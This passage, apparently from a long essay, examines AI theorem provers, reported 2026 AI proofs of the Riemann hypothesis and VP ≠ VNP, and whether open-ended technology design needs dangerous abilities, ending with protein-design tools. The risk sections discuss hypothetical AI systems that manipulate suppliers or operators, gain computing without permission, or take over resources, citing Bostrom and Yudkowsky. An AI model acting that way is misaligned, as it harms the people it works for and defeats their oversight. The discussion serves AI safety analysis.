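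4. The network practised on these statements by reinforcement learning. The system told it at random to prove or disprove a statement, and the network learned from the attempts that Lean confirmed. This took about 80,000 days of computing on one of Google's AI chips, spread over many chips.

For a very hard problem, AlphaProof can continue training on the problem itself. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of the prover then trains on both the variants and the original. It can learn a method on an easier variant and apply it to the original.

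Hubert and colleagues measured how much this helps on problems from the Putnam competition for university students. With two minutes of computing on one chip per problem, AlphaProof solved 27.9 per cent. With 12 hours, it solved 39.4 per cent. With additional training that took an average of 500 chip-days per problem, it solved 56.1 per cent. It needed this training for all three of its solutions at the 2024 olympiad. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems there. Combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) was also its weakest subject on earlier olympiads.

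AlphaProof's goals and subgoals are all statements in Lean, so its search has no goals outside mathematics. It is rewarded only for short proofs.

### How much people supplied

AlphaProof is a less pure example than AlphaZero, which started from the rules alone. People wrote the text used in its first stage of training, as well as the Mathlib proofs and the million original problems. Gemini, which had learned from very broad data, translated the problems and wrote the variants. At the olympiad, four of the problems asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. For these, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

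None of this gives AlphaProof much of a model of people. Gemini surely has one, but it is a separate program that supplied exercises and guesses, which human experts could also have supplied, though far more slowly. The prover's own early training is a more serious complication because it involved predicting text written for or about people, such as the comments programmers write for each other and textbook problems about sharing cakes or catching trains. A little knowledge of what people want may help in predicting such text.

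AlphaZero's designers know from its inputs and training that it can represent only a board. Nobody can be as confident that AlphaProof can represent only mathematics. AlphaProof sends its tactics to Lean rather than to a person, which limits what it can do, but a developer could change this, as with any limit on outputs.

AI can learn to do some mathematics without human examples. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which learned from about 100 million synthetic theorems. To produce them, a computer drew random figures, deduced everything it could about them, and traced each conclusion back to the steps that led to it. A small language model trained on these examples learned to suggest additional points and lines, and a deduction program worked out the other steps. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry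 problems. Google DeepMind (2024) used an improved version, AlphaGeometry 2, alongside AlphaProof at the olympiad.

AlphaGeometry's training contained nothing about people, so its skill can't have depended on a model of them. But olympiad geometry is a small part of mathematics in which a few rules generate endless interesting theorems. In most other areas, random deductions would mainly produce trivial theorems. Mathematicians took centuries to learn which questions are worth asking, and AlphaProof benefited from that work through problems written by humans.

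### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 general-purpose models surpassed AlphaProof's olympiad result. *AlphaProof at the IMO* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think and a system from OpenAI reached gold-medal level. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language. *When AI Learned to Prove* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Aristotle, a more specialised system from the company Harmonic, proved five of the six problems in Lean.

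Olympiad problems have known solutions and use a fairly standard set of ideas. Hubert and colleagues expected research to be much harder for AlphaProof, because mathematicians also have to invent new concepts. But in 2026 general-purpose models began to solve research problems. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the first fairly famous one was a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, which an OpenAI model settled in May. In September another OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, sometimes predict infinite speeds, as Scientific American reported. In October OpenAI released 722 papers at once. It later retracted three, none of which had come with Lean code, because of a sign error.

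One of the October papers proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alexander Dunn, who called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new ideas, so in this case at least, wide knowledge of the existing literature was more useful than they had thought.

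The full Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

The function extends to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. If he was right, a standard estimate for the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*.

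On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, almost seven times as long as Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after it had passed all four of Buzzard's tests. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two programs confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof, using an exported copy that could not run any code hidden in the original files.

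Alpöge had a large part in finding the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an announcement in which he writes that he set the direction by combining two ideas from a simplified problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. For example, the argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain should be. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a comparison between Alpöge's months of guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

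Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture is that some polynomials have no short recipe made of additions and multiplications, even though each of their terms is easy to describe. The standard example is the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, one picks an entry from each row without using any column twice, multiplies the entries, and adds up the products for every possible choice. The permanent has no short recipe, although the determinant, which is the same sum with some of the plus signs changed to minus, does have one.

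*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two releases came about four hours apart and that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. Claude's role was larger than in the Riemann proof. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude discovered the result and wrote the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation.

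张 also reports that Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. Neither proof settles the better-known question of P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks settling it will take new mathematical methods.

### Specialised provers in 2026

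The most famous new proofs of 2026 came from general-purpose models. This doesn't show that a specialised prover would have failed, because the systems worked on different problems, with different budgets and amounts of human help. Hubert and colleagues compared AlphaProof directly with specialised provers from 2025. On the Putnam problems, the best of these provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 5.3 per cent, less than a tenth of AlphaProof's best score.

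Companies that specialise in mathematics have since done impressive work translating known proofs into Lean. Hales describes how, in March 2026, Math Inc. formalised the solution to sphere packing in 24 dimensions. Axiom later announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. But general-purpose models are strong at this too. Claude took 11 days to produce Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

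We also can't infer much about what a system knows from its company's speciality. A prover that produces only Lean may have started as a language model trained on most of the internet, and using it only for proofs doesn't remove what it learned there. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), by Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, describes AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". The main remaining advantage of a specialised prover may be that it is cheap to run and easy to confine, rather than that it finds better proofs.

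### The canary

Williams quotes Yudkowsky as writing, after the Riemann announcement, that the hypothesis had been "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In the longer statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched, but not yet to weapons grade. He expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI.

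In his 2021 comment on Ngo's written case for optimism, Yudkowsky had accepted that an AI might prove the hypothesis before any catastrophe. That fits with calling it a canary, since a canary is only useful if it gives warning before the disaster. But the prover he had described to Ngo in conversation was fairly shallow, and Claude is a general-purpose model.

His argument is about a training method, not about what a prover can do. AlphaZero's method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but each copy could play only one game. Likewise, a method that produces superhuman mathematicians might also produce superhuman AI researchers, or superhuman salespeople if a company rewarded the model for every sale. The mathematician would not have to be good at sales. But that is less comforting if companies use the method to train one general-purpose model for all these tasks, since it would then have all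 the skills.

Williams also considers the opposite reading, that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right, because proving theorems doesn't test practical skills like planning.

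In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to improve its chances. Nothing like that happened in 2026. This is only weak evidence against Bostrom's argument, which concerned a much more capable system pursuing the proof without limit, whereas Claude worked under a mathematician's direction. But it does show that proving the theorem did not require anything like the power Bostrom imagined.

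### Does a prover need to know about people?

Proving theorems may well require no model of people. A Lean statement doesn't mention them, the kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, and AlphaGeometry solved hard problems without human examples. Yet the strongest provers now have such a model, because they are general-purpose systems that learned from human writing. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it found a different result about the zeta function. Claude offered to write a paper about the result and recommended that a human number theorist check the work, which a system that could only output Lean could not have done.

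The task-relative version of the entanglement claim looks weak for theorem proving, since nothing in the task seems to require a dangerous ability. The method-relative version looks stronger, because the methods companies use have produced provers that also understand people. But these models learned about people from text, mostly before they became good at mathematics, so their example doesn't show that one skill produced the other.

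Breadth may have helped the general-purpose models in several ways. They were trained on a great deal of mathematics, though a narrow prover could be too. They can write and organise millions of lines of code. They can also take direction in ordinary language. This was important for the Riemann proof, because Alpöge had to explain his ideas to Claude. He could perhaps have given a narrow prover the same direction as a series of formal statements, but that would have been much slower.

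The answer also depends on what people want from a prover. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and learn from. By that standard, the 17 million lines are not yet a proof. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that when Alpöge had AI write the argument in ordinary language, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an unreadable "travesty". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that even his short outline made no sense to experts.

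To explain a proof well, a system has to predict what its readers know and where they will get lost, so it needs a model of people. Yudkowsky did not include explanation when he said that a harmless prover was plausible. A narrow system could sensibly find proofs and leave people, or a separate program, to explain them, but the explanation is a large part of a proof's value because mathematicians need to understand a result to build on it.

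Researchers could test how much broad training data matters by training two provers with the same design and amount of computing. One would learn from ordinary broad data. The other would learn only from mathematics and code, with comments, word problems and other references to people removed, and with synthetic mathematics added to replace the missing text. Both would then practise in Lean and attempt problems still unsolved when their training ended. If the filtered prover kept up, the broad data would have been convenient but not necessary. If it fell further behind as the problems got harder, the removed text would have helped, though not necessarily because of its information about people.

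The same pair would help to test Yudkowsky's suggestion that skill at proving theorems can generalise to manipulating humans. The filtered prover could not use the rules of logic to deduce what people are like, but its training might have made it quicker to learn about them. Researchers could copy it before and after its practice in Lean, give both copies the same small amount of text about people, and see which one then predicts people's beliefs and actions better. If the practice made a large difference, even a prover that knew nothing about people would be closer to being dangerous than it looked.

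## The argument that designing new technology differs in kind

Unlike a theorem prover, a system that designs a new kind of machine has to find out things about the physical world that logic alone can't reveal, such as which alloy will crack or which supplier will deliver late. In a 2021 discussion of nanomachines with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that anyone with a specific idea of why nobody has an AI nanoengineer yet would see that the job takes different kinds of thinking from protein folding.

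We can set out the argument behind this remark in five steps.

1. People specify open-ended technology design by an outcome in the physical world, because they don't know the steps.
2. The way to that outcome leads past new and varied obstacles. No dataset, simulator or automatic checker covers them, and failures cost too much to repeat a million times.
3. Overcoming these obstacles takes hypotheses about the real world, planned experiments, and means-end search across many fields.
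4. The machinery that does all this works equally well on people, on the system itself and on resources.
5. So a system that can do open-ended technology design has dangerous abilities or is close to having them.

The first four steps are premises and the fifth is the conclusion. If the argument holds, it supports the task-relative version of the entanglement claim, or at least the nearness version. Much of steps 2 to 4 comes from Yudkowsky. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) gives a more careful account of which tasks an argument like this covers. Barnett and Gillen both worked at MIRI but wrote in a personal capacity.

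### What science requires beyond proof

In the 2021 conversation, Ngo wanted to move from proving theorems to solving scientific problems, and Yudkowsky asked him to guess why that would be "significantly thornier". Ngo's first guess was that people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor. Training that rewards human approval rewards flattery and well-hidden mistakes whenever they win approval, but neither helps a proof pass Lean, a proof-checking program.

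Yudkowsky's other two factors were the need for hypotheses about the real world and the need to think up experiments. Choosing an experiment takes planning. Suppose a new bearing keeps seizing up, and an engineer suspects either heat or dust. Running it hot in a dusty room is useless, because it would seize either way. In a clean room, a hot bearing would seize only if heat is the cause. To find this test, the engineer has to imagine several set-ups, predict what would happen in each under each hypothesis, and pick one where the predictions differ. This is means-end search in the real world, with information as the goal.

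AlphaFold predicts facts about the real world but never decides what to measure. AlphaProof does neither.

### Four properties of a hard task

Barnett and Gillen use "hard" as a technical term for tasks with four properties.

- The search space is large. The task takes many actions, and only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences succeed.
- The task is outcome-oriented. People can describe success in advance but don't know how to get there.
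- The task is novel, meaning that the AI has to do things its initial training didn't cover.
- The task is diverse, meaning that it takes a wide range of skills.

The argument is about projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, and an AI that would make such research about 30 times faster. It does not cover easier work, such as writing fairly simple code, which its proponents think an AI can do usefully and safely.

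The table compares four tasks on these properties. The last row comes from Yudkowsky's point about the cost of failure.

| | Chess | Protein prediction | Theorem proving | Designing a new kind of machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large search space | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome-oriented | Yes, within fixed rules | No, the system estimates a fact | Yes, within fixed rules | Yes, and the outcome is physical |
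| Novelty | New positions, same rules | New proteins, mostly with known relatives | New lemmas and sometimes new concepts | New obstacles and undiscovered facts |
| Diversity | One skill | One skill | Many branches of one subject | Physics, materials, testing, manufacturing, purchasing |
| Cost of a failed attempt | A little computing | A little computing, once laboratories have supplied the answers | A little computing | Materials and months of work, sometimes lives |

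The first row doesn't distinguish the tasks, and theorem proving scores high on the second and fairly high on the third. Barnett and Gillen's own examples of very large scientific projects include the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. So difficulty is not what sets design apart. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may well be harder to find than a better pump, but it can be checked without building anything.

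### An outcome instead of a recipe

Someone who wants a cake can hand over exact instructions, or can ask for a cake and leave the cook to work out the steps. With cancer, only the second is possible. Barnett and Gillen suggest asking for a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. They define a goal of this type with the formula

$$MI(a;\, g \mid s) \le \varepsilon$$

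Here *a* stands for the AI's early actions, *s* for the relevant facts about the future, and *g* for whether the AI met the goal. *MI* is mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one thing by finding out another, and *ε* is a small number. Once we know how things turned out, we learn almost nothing more about whether the AI succeeded by finding out what it did. For example, if the goal is to cure a patient, the AI succeeds if the patient is cured, whichever drug it used. By contrast, we judge whether the AI followed a rule such as "always act kindly" by its behaviour, not by the eventual results.

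Step 1 is true almost by definition, but by itself it does little to show that designing new technology differs in kind. AlphaProof also pursues a result by steps that nobody gave it, and Barnett and Gillen describe winning at chess as a mixture of a constraint (the legal moves) and an outcome (checkmate). The important words in step 1 are "in the physical world". Lean accepts only valid steps, so a prover can't reach its goal any other way, whereas a system asked for a working rocket could steal the steel to build it.

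Engineers can respond by asking the AI for a drawing of an engine with a given thrust and weight, rather than a working rocket, and scoring the drawing by calculation. The AI's goal is then a property of a document, and stealing steel would not improve the score. I think this is a good response as far as the calculations can be trusted. Step 2 is about whether they can be.

### A million failures

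*AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, argues in point 11 that a million failures at nanotechnology would be too expensive, so a successful system must generalise far beyond its training. AlphaZero could play millions of games because a lost game used only a little computing. A laboratory that built and tested one prototype nanomachine a day would need more than 2,700 years to fail a million times. Yudkowsky thinks even a thousand failures are out of the question for his pivotal use of nanotechnology, burning all the GPUs, because people would notice the attempts.

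Barnett and Gillen reach a similar conclusion by comparing two ways of using computing power. A system could prepare a response to every possible obstacle in advance, or it could work out responses as obstacles arise. If a project has 20 stages and any one of ten obstacles can occur at each, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences of obstacles to prepare for. A system that responds as obstacles arise has to solve only 20 problems. They don't claim that it will solve all of them. A walking robot, for example, may recover from a gentle push but be helpless once someone knocks it down.

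Learned simulators are the main reason to doubt step 2. MuZero learned its own model of each game, and AlphaFold lets a biologist try out a protein sequence without months of laboratory work. In a forum exchange with the report's authors, one critic argued that an engineering problem is simpler when the answer need not depend on how the AI's outputs will affect the real world, and that a designer could then optimise entirely inside a simulation. The critic added that a simulation of building a fusion reactor should not include much detail about people who might try to obstruct construction.

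But somebody has to make the simulator. *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, another forum debate, turned to a proposal for robots that learn to predict what their cameras will see next and plan with those predictions. The proposal's defender agreed that the robots would have to build millions of easier things before they could attempt a fusion reactor. The defender also said that a person would choose a stellarator, which confines hot gas with twisted magnets, over a design based on lasers, and that the AI would get jobs like designing the power substation. These answers are sensible, but they concede a good deal, because a substation is old technology and practice on easier machines helps least with the first machine of a new kind.

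A simulator that makes errors can still be very useful. Suppose one candidate design in 10,000 works, and the simulator rejects 1 per cent of the designs that work and passes 1 per cent of those that don't. Out of a million candidates, it passes 99 of the 100 that work and 9,999 of those that don't. Engineers then have to build about 100 designs to find one that works, instead of about 10,000.

The real figure would probably be worse, because a search selects for high scores, and some of the highest will be the simulator's mistakes. AlphaFold 3, for example, placed ATP in binding sites that could no longer hold it. Still, a hundred real failures is very different from a million. Step 2 looks right about technologies for which no one has useful data or equations, but too strong for the many fields where people can simulate most of what matters.

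### A little knowledge of the world

Ngo objected to step 3 because he saw modelling the real world as "a very continuous variable", ranging from physics equations that hardly differ from mathematics problems to human beings running around in physical bodies. He thought an AI might solve scientific problems with very little self-awareness, by which he meant knowing that it is an AI and that people are training it. He also pointed out that a file of results from a particle collider is very unlike the sights and sounds that reach a body.

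Ngo and Yudkowsky then discussed how doing science could lead a system to model itself. Yudkowsky argued that a scientist has to infer what caused an observation. An odd reading may come from the sample, the instrument, the technician, or the program that analysed the data, and that program may be the AI itself. He distinguished whether science requires a system to model itself from whether developers might build a system so close to doing so that it would stumble into it if that helped even slightly. Ngo thought this was unlikely without strong pressure from training, and neither had evidence that could settle the question.

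Yudkowsky conceded that science done only on observations the AI had no part in causing is "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He thought that taking away the experiments removes an important part of the problem's structure, much as pure mathematics does by not describing anything on Earth. But he added that training might produce an active scientist anyway, if that happened to be a simple solution, and that he knew of no pivotal use that needed only passive science.

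Much of science is passive, meaning that the learner has no part in causing the data. Astronomers can't experiment on galaxies, and AlphaFold learned from structures that other people had chosen to measure. Design is harder to do passively, because nobody has measurements of a machine that doesn't exist. People could choose and run the experiments and pass the results to the AI. The AI's earlier reports would influence their choices, so it would have some part in causing the data, but it would not need to be good at planning experiments.

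Ngo tried to apply the point about degrees to action as well as knowledge. He argued that doing good science requires much less impact on the world than running a company. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of impact matters less than the underlying abilities, since anyone who could produce a single mRNA vaccine in the 16th century could produce a great many. Ngo agreed, but he thought a system could have a limited ability to reason about its effects on the world, depending on its training data. Its understanding would be shallow, which one could confirm by showing that it fails on a case slightly outside its training.

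This test result would be reassuring about safety, but it would also suggest that the system couldn't design the rocket. Open-ended design mostly involves slightly unusual problems, so a system that fails on them can't do it. Ngo's scale is real, but the systems at its safe end are not the useful ones.

### Beavers and iron claws

According to step 3, the search also has to run across many fields. Yudkowsky wondered whether an AI could build nanotechnology the way a beaver builds a dam, with several specialised learning abilities and no general one. As evidence against this, he noted that many animals would benefit from iron claws, but none has evolved to look for ore, burn wood into charcoal and smelt the iron in a clay furnace.

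A 2007 text quoted in a comment on *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* makes the same point about squirrels. In its example, a nut eaten today becomes fat, which helps the squirrel survive the winter and have offspring months later. Evolution shaped the squirrel's behavior around this chain of causes, but the squirrel can't imagine it. According to the text, only humans can follow such long chains of causes across so many domains.

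Ngo had two replies. The first was that some things engineers find trivial, such as a spinning wheel, are very hard for evolution, so the absence of iron claws is weaker evidence than it seems about what training can produce. The second was that beavers have no one to help them, whereas humans can do the parts of a task that a less than general AI can't. This second reply leads to an alternative way of organising the work.

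### Who splits the project?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed the alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that AI could supply a very wide range of abilities as separate services. Each would perform a bounded task with limited time and resources, then deliver its result. People would set the aims and choose among the options. For a fusion rocket, one service might design the magnets, another might design the cooling, and a third might check their designs for faults, and none would need any information about the steel supplier.

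The usual reply is that splitting the project into tasks is the hard part. In *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, the defender of bounded tasks estimates that there are about ten viable designs for a fusion reactor, which "just" need thousands of person-years of engineering and a lot of money. If so, physicists have already done much of the splitting, over several decades. For a technology that nobody has outlined, the list of tasks changes as the work goes on. Barnett and Gillen give the example of Hodgkin and Huxley, who worked out how nerves carry signals. Their experiment depended on the discovery that some squids have nerve fibres large enough to take an electrode. Someone planning the project in advance would have been unlikely to include a study of squid.

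Barnett and Gillen also think human direction is slow. To decide what an AI should learn next, a person has to understand the problem and the AI's weaknesses, and some skills look useful only in hindsight. If the person gives up and takes the AI's advice about what to learn, Barnett and Gillen say the AI is "using the human as a puppet", although they grant the person might still refuse something obviously harmful.

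If people keep a share *h* of the original work and do it at their usual speed, the project can go at most 1/*h* times faster, even if the AI does everything else instantly. A thirtyfold speedup therefore leaves people with at most about 3 per cent of the work. If they keep 20 per cent, so that they can split up the project, choose the experiments and deal with other people, the project can go at most five times faster.

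The reply to Drexler therefore works against anyone who wants the full thirtyfold speedup, but it is much weaker against someone who would be satisfied with a fivefold one. Whoever splits the project must be a generalist, and so able to understand and persuade others, but that generalist can be a human. A rival who hands the whole job to an AI might then finish several times sooner. That is a serious problem, but it concerns the practical version of the entanglement claim and doesn't make the magnet service any more dangerous.

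### From bad steel to a difficult supplier

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Barnett and Gillen illustrate this step, perhaps unintentionally, with someone designing a fusion rocket, who has to talk to the steel producer, test the steel, and renegotiate or change suppliers if it isn't good enough. A competent human engineer moves between problems in metallurgy, such as bad steel, and problems in psychology, such as a supplier who won't renegotiate, without noticing the change.

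Barnett and Gillen argue that a system which has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another one "in roughly the same reference class". Which new obstacles this covers depends on how wide the class is. A new kind of crack surely belongs with the old kinds. The problem with the supplier belongs there too if the system has learned about people, but otherwise it's hard to see why it would.

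Yudkowsky expects a wide class because he thinks difficult problems contain many subproblems. An easy way to solve them all is with patterns that overlap and fit together, and he expects training to find these before it finds a separate trick for each subproblem. He also thinks that humans distinguish between making things and managing people but the AI does not, since in both cases it produces outputs that lead to a result. He told Ngo that "the work you're trying to do" is dangerous, however the system does it.

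This conflates two things that a system needs, the machinery for search and the beliefs to apply it to. In the belief–desire model of action, which *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* summarises, an agent acts in ways that it believes will bring about what it desires. A system with no beliefs about inspectors can't believe that flattering the inspector will get its design approved, however good its search is. In a later comment on *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training*, Gillen stands by the arguments but says he now stresses that certain tasks require true beliefs about reality, where the report stressed goals. He regards the two as ultimately the same, but the new wording makes it easier to ask which true beliefs a given task requires. A magnet designer needs many about magnets and perhaps none about inspectors.

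The difficulty is that a system that is good at science can acquire new beliefs. For example, a system analysing sensor readings from a laboratory might find that the noise rises at nine every weekday morning and falls at weekends. The best hypothesis would be that something outside it keeps a weekly schedule. That is still very far from being able to manipulate people, which takes language, a detailed idea of what particular people want, and chances to try things out on them. Developers can restrict all of these, for instance by cleaning the data, but a system that is good at forming hypotheses will learn more from any remaining traces of people than AlphaFold could.

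Step 4 is more convincing for resources than for people. Anyone who designs a machine must already reason about limited time, energy and materials, and computing time for more simulations is another such resource. A design system could easily work out that more computing would help, but getting it without permission would take hacking or persuasion.

Some critics accept that the system would have the capabilities the argument describes but dispute how it would use them. Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, defended the link between handling new obstacles and pursuing goals. One reply was that outstanding research may require the ability to think in a goal-directed way but not the habit of optimising the whole universe. A commenter on *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe* suggested that an AI's goals could refer to concepts it keeps refining with human feedback. Both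 suggestions may be right, but they concern how a capable system would behave rather than what it would be able to do.

### A difference in kind or a long scale?

Each property in the table is, on its own, a matter of degree. Barnett and Gillen say this about difficulty, and they place novelty on a scale from copying training data, through finding new strategies in Go, to inventing special relativity from scratch.

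A task can also turn out to need less general intelligence than expected. Yudkowsky told Ngo that in 2008 some people had doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. He had expected that one could, and that it would do so on its way to nanotechnology. But he admitted that he could not have predicted that AlphaFold 2 would do it by 2021 with less general intelligence than a human. He was right that the problem was soluble but did not foresee how narrow a system could solve it. This is a reason to be cautious about similar intuitions concerning nanomachines, though only a moderate one, because nanomachines have no counterpart to the Protein Data Bank.

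It doesn't help much that a dangerous ability comes in degrees if a small amount is enough to do the damage. Ngo hoped that training might produce a system that spends 99 per cent of its effort on the technical problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal.

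The scale also has something like a step in two places. A system that plans its own experiments needs means-end search in the real world, while one that only interprets other people's data may not. A system whose work involves dealing with people needs a model of them, which a system that works only with magnets can do without. Where these steps come depends on which jobs people keep for themselves, so neither is at a fixed point in a machine's design.

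For that reason I don't think "designing new technology" names a single level of danger. The danger depends most on whether people give the AI parts of a project or all of it. If people pick the concept, run the experiments and talk to the suppliers, the AI's part can resemble protein prediction with worse data, and the argument fails at step 4. If a company gives an AI a goal and a budget and wants a working machine developed 30 times as fast as usual, the AI will have to plan experiments and handle whatever gets in the way, including people, so step 5 is probably correct.

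## How far narrow tools have gone in designing real technology

Engineers and biologists already use narrow AI tools to design new things, including working proteins and parts of the chips in Google's data centres. These projects are a good test of the argument that open-ended technology design requires dangerous abilities, because in each one we can see what the tool did and what people or general-purpose models did.

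### Proteins made to order

Protein design reverses the problem that AlphaFold solves. The designer starts with a shape or a job, such as binding to part of a virus, and looks for a chain of amino acids that will fold into that shape or do that job. RFdiffusion, a tool from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, generates the shape. Watson, Juergens and colleagues built it from a network that predicts protein structures (*De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, 2023). They took known structures, shifted and turned the amino acids at random in up to 200 small steps, and trained the network to recover the originals.

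To design a new protein, RFdiffusion starts with amino acids in random positions. At each step it predicts a finished structure, moves the amino acids part of the way there and adds a little noise. The user can steer this by supplying a target to bind, a symmetry, or a fragment whose position must not change. The result is a backbone without a sequence, so a second network, ProteinMPNN, generates sequences that should fold into it, usually eight. Finally, AlphaFold 2 predicts how each sequence will fold. A design passes only if AlphaFold's confidence score is high and its prediction lies within 2 ångströms of the intended shape overall and within 1 ångström at any functional site the user supplied.

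Watson and colleagues then made and tested hundreds of designs in the laboratory. One of them binds haemagglutinin, a protein on the surface of the influenza virus, and its measured structure was nearly identical to the design. Many designs look little like any known protein. AlphaFold has trouble with artificially altered proteins, but its predictions for these designs were better than that would suggest, perhaps because many of them were extremely stable and so easier to predict than an average natural protein.

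None of the three networks had any information about people, helped decide that a protein that binds haemagglutinin would be worth having, or ran the tests.

### From holding a molecule to changing it

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. FutureHouse, a research organisation that helped to develop a newer design model, calls designing an enzyme "a fundamentally harder problem" than designing a protein that binds a molecule, because an enzyme also has to transform the molecule. Serine hydrolases, for example, break chemical links called ester bonds. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Enzymes* explains that they do this in six steps, in which three amino acids work with water. A design that suits one step perfectly may interfere with the next.

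In *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, Lauko, Pellock and colleagues (2024) used RFdiffusion to build new proteins around this trio of amino acids. In one round they added a filter to check that the trio was already in position for the reaction, and the share of designs that broke ester bonds rose from 1.6 to 5.2 per cent. These figures come from *Do in-silico metrics filter designed enzymes for catalysis?* by Zhang, Zhang and Deng (2026), who point out that other things also change between rounds, so the filter may not account for the whole increase.

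The tools have since improved quickly. Users of the original RFdiffusion had to specify where in the chain each key amino acid would sit, but RFdiffusion2, from 2025, determines the positions automatically. On a benchmark of 41 active sites (the parts of enzymes where the reactions happen), RFdiffusion2 produced a passing design for all 41, compared with 16 for the original. *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3* reports that RFdiffusion3, which represents every atom, beat RFdiffusion2 on 37 of them. Complexa, a competing tool, also beat RFdiffusion2 on almost all the tasks, according to *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026).

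But the benchmark checks only whether software predicts that a design puts the right atoms in the right places. Laboratory results are better evidence, and they have improved too. For one type of enzyme, researchers used RFdiffusion3 to generate 130,000 backbones, filtered them with AlphaFold 3 and tested 190 designs. About 34 of these (18 per cent) were enzymes that could carry out the reaction repeatedly, compared with 1 to 2 per cent in earlier projects.

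This progress counts against the premise that failures in technology design are too expensive for trial and error. The researchers needed 190 physical tests rather than a million because software had rejected nearly all the other candidates. However, the software is much worse at evaluating enzymes than this suggests. Zhang and colleagues tested 33 measures that designers use as filters. One test used 21 pairs of structures, each with an active enzyme and its inactive precursor, which has the same key amino acids in almost the same arrangement. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best measure scored 0.61, while the best of 39 meaningless measures would typically reach 0.63 by luck.

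The measures did better on 192 designed enzymes, where the best scored 0.80, though only 16 of those designs had a reported activity. The filters seem good at rejecting proteins that won't fold properly but rather poor at recognising the ones that will catalyse a reaction, so researchers still need to test for that in the laboratory.

### Who does what in an enzyme project

Suppose a recycling company wants an enzyme that breaks down polyester waste in hot water. The table follows the project from start to finish.

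| Step | Usually done by | What is open-ended about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the reaction and set targets for cost, speed and temperature | Person | Deciding which problem is worth solving |
| 2. Work out the chemical steps and sketch an ideal active site | Person, with chemistry software | Finding a way for the reaction to happen |
| 3. Generate many thousands of backbones around the active site | Narrow tool | Nothing |
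| 4. Choose amino acids for each backbone | Narrow tool | Nothing |
| 5. Predict the structures and select about 200 designs | Narrow tools, run by a person or a general-purpose agent | Deciding which predictions to trust |
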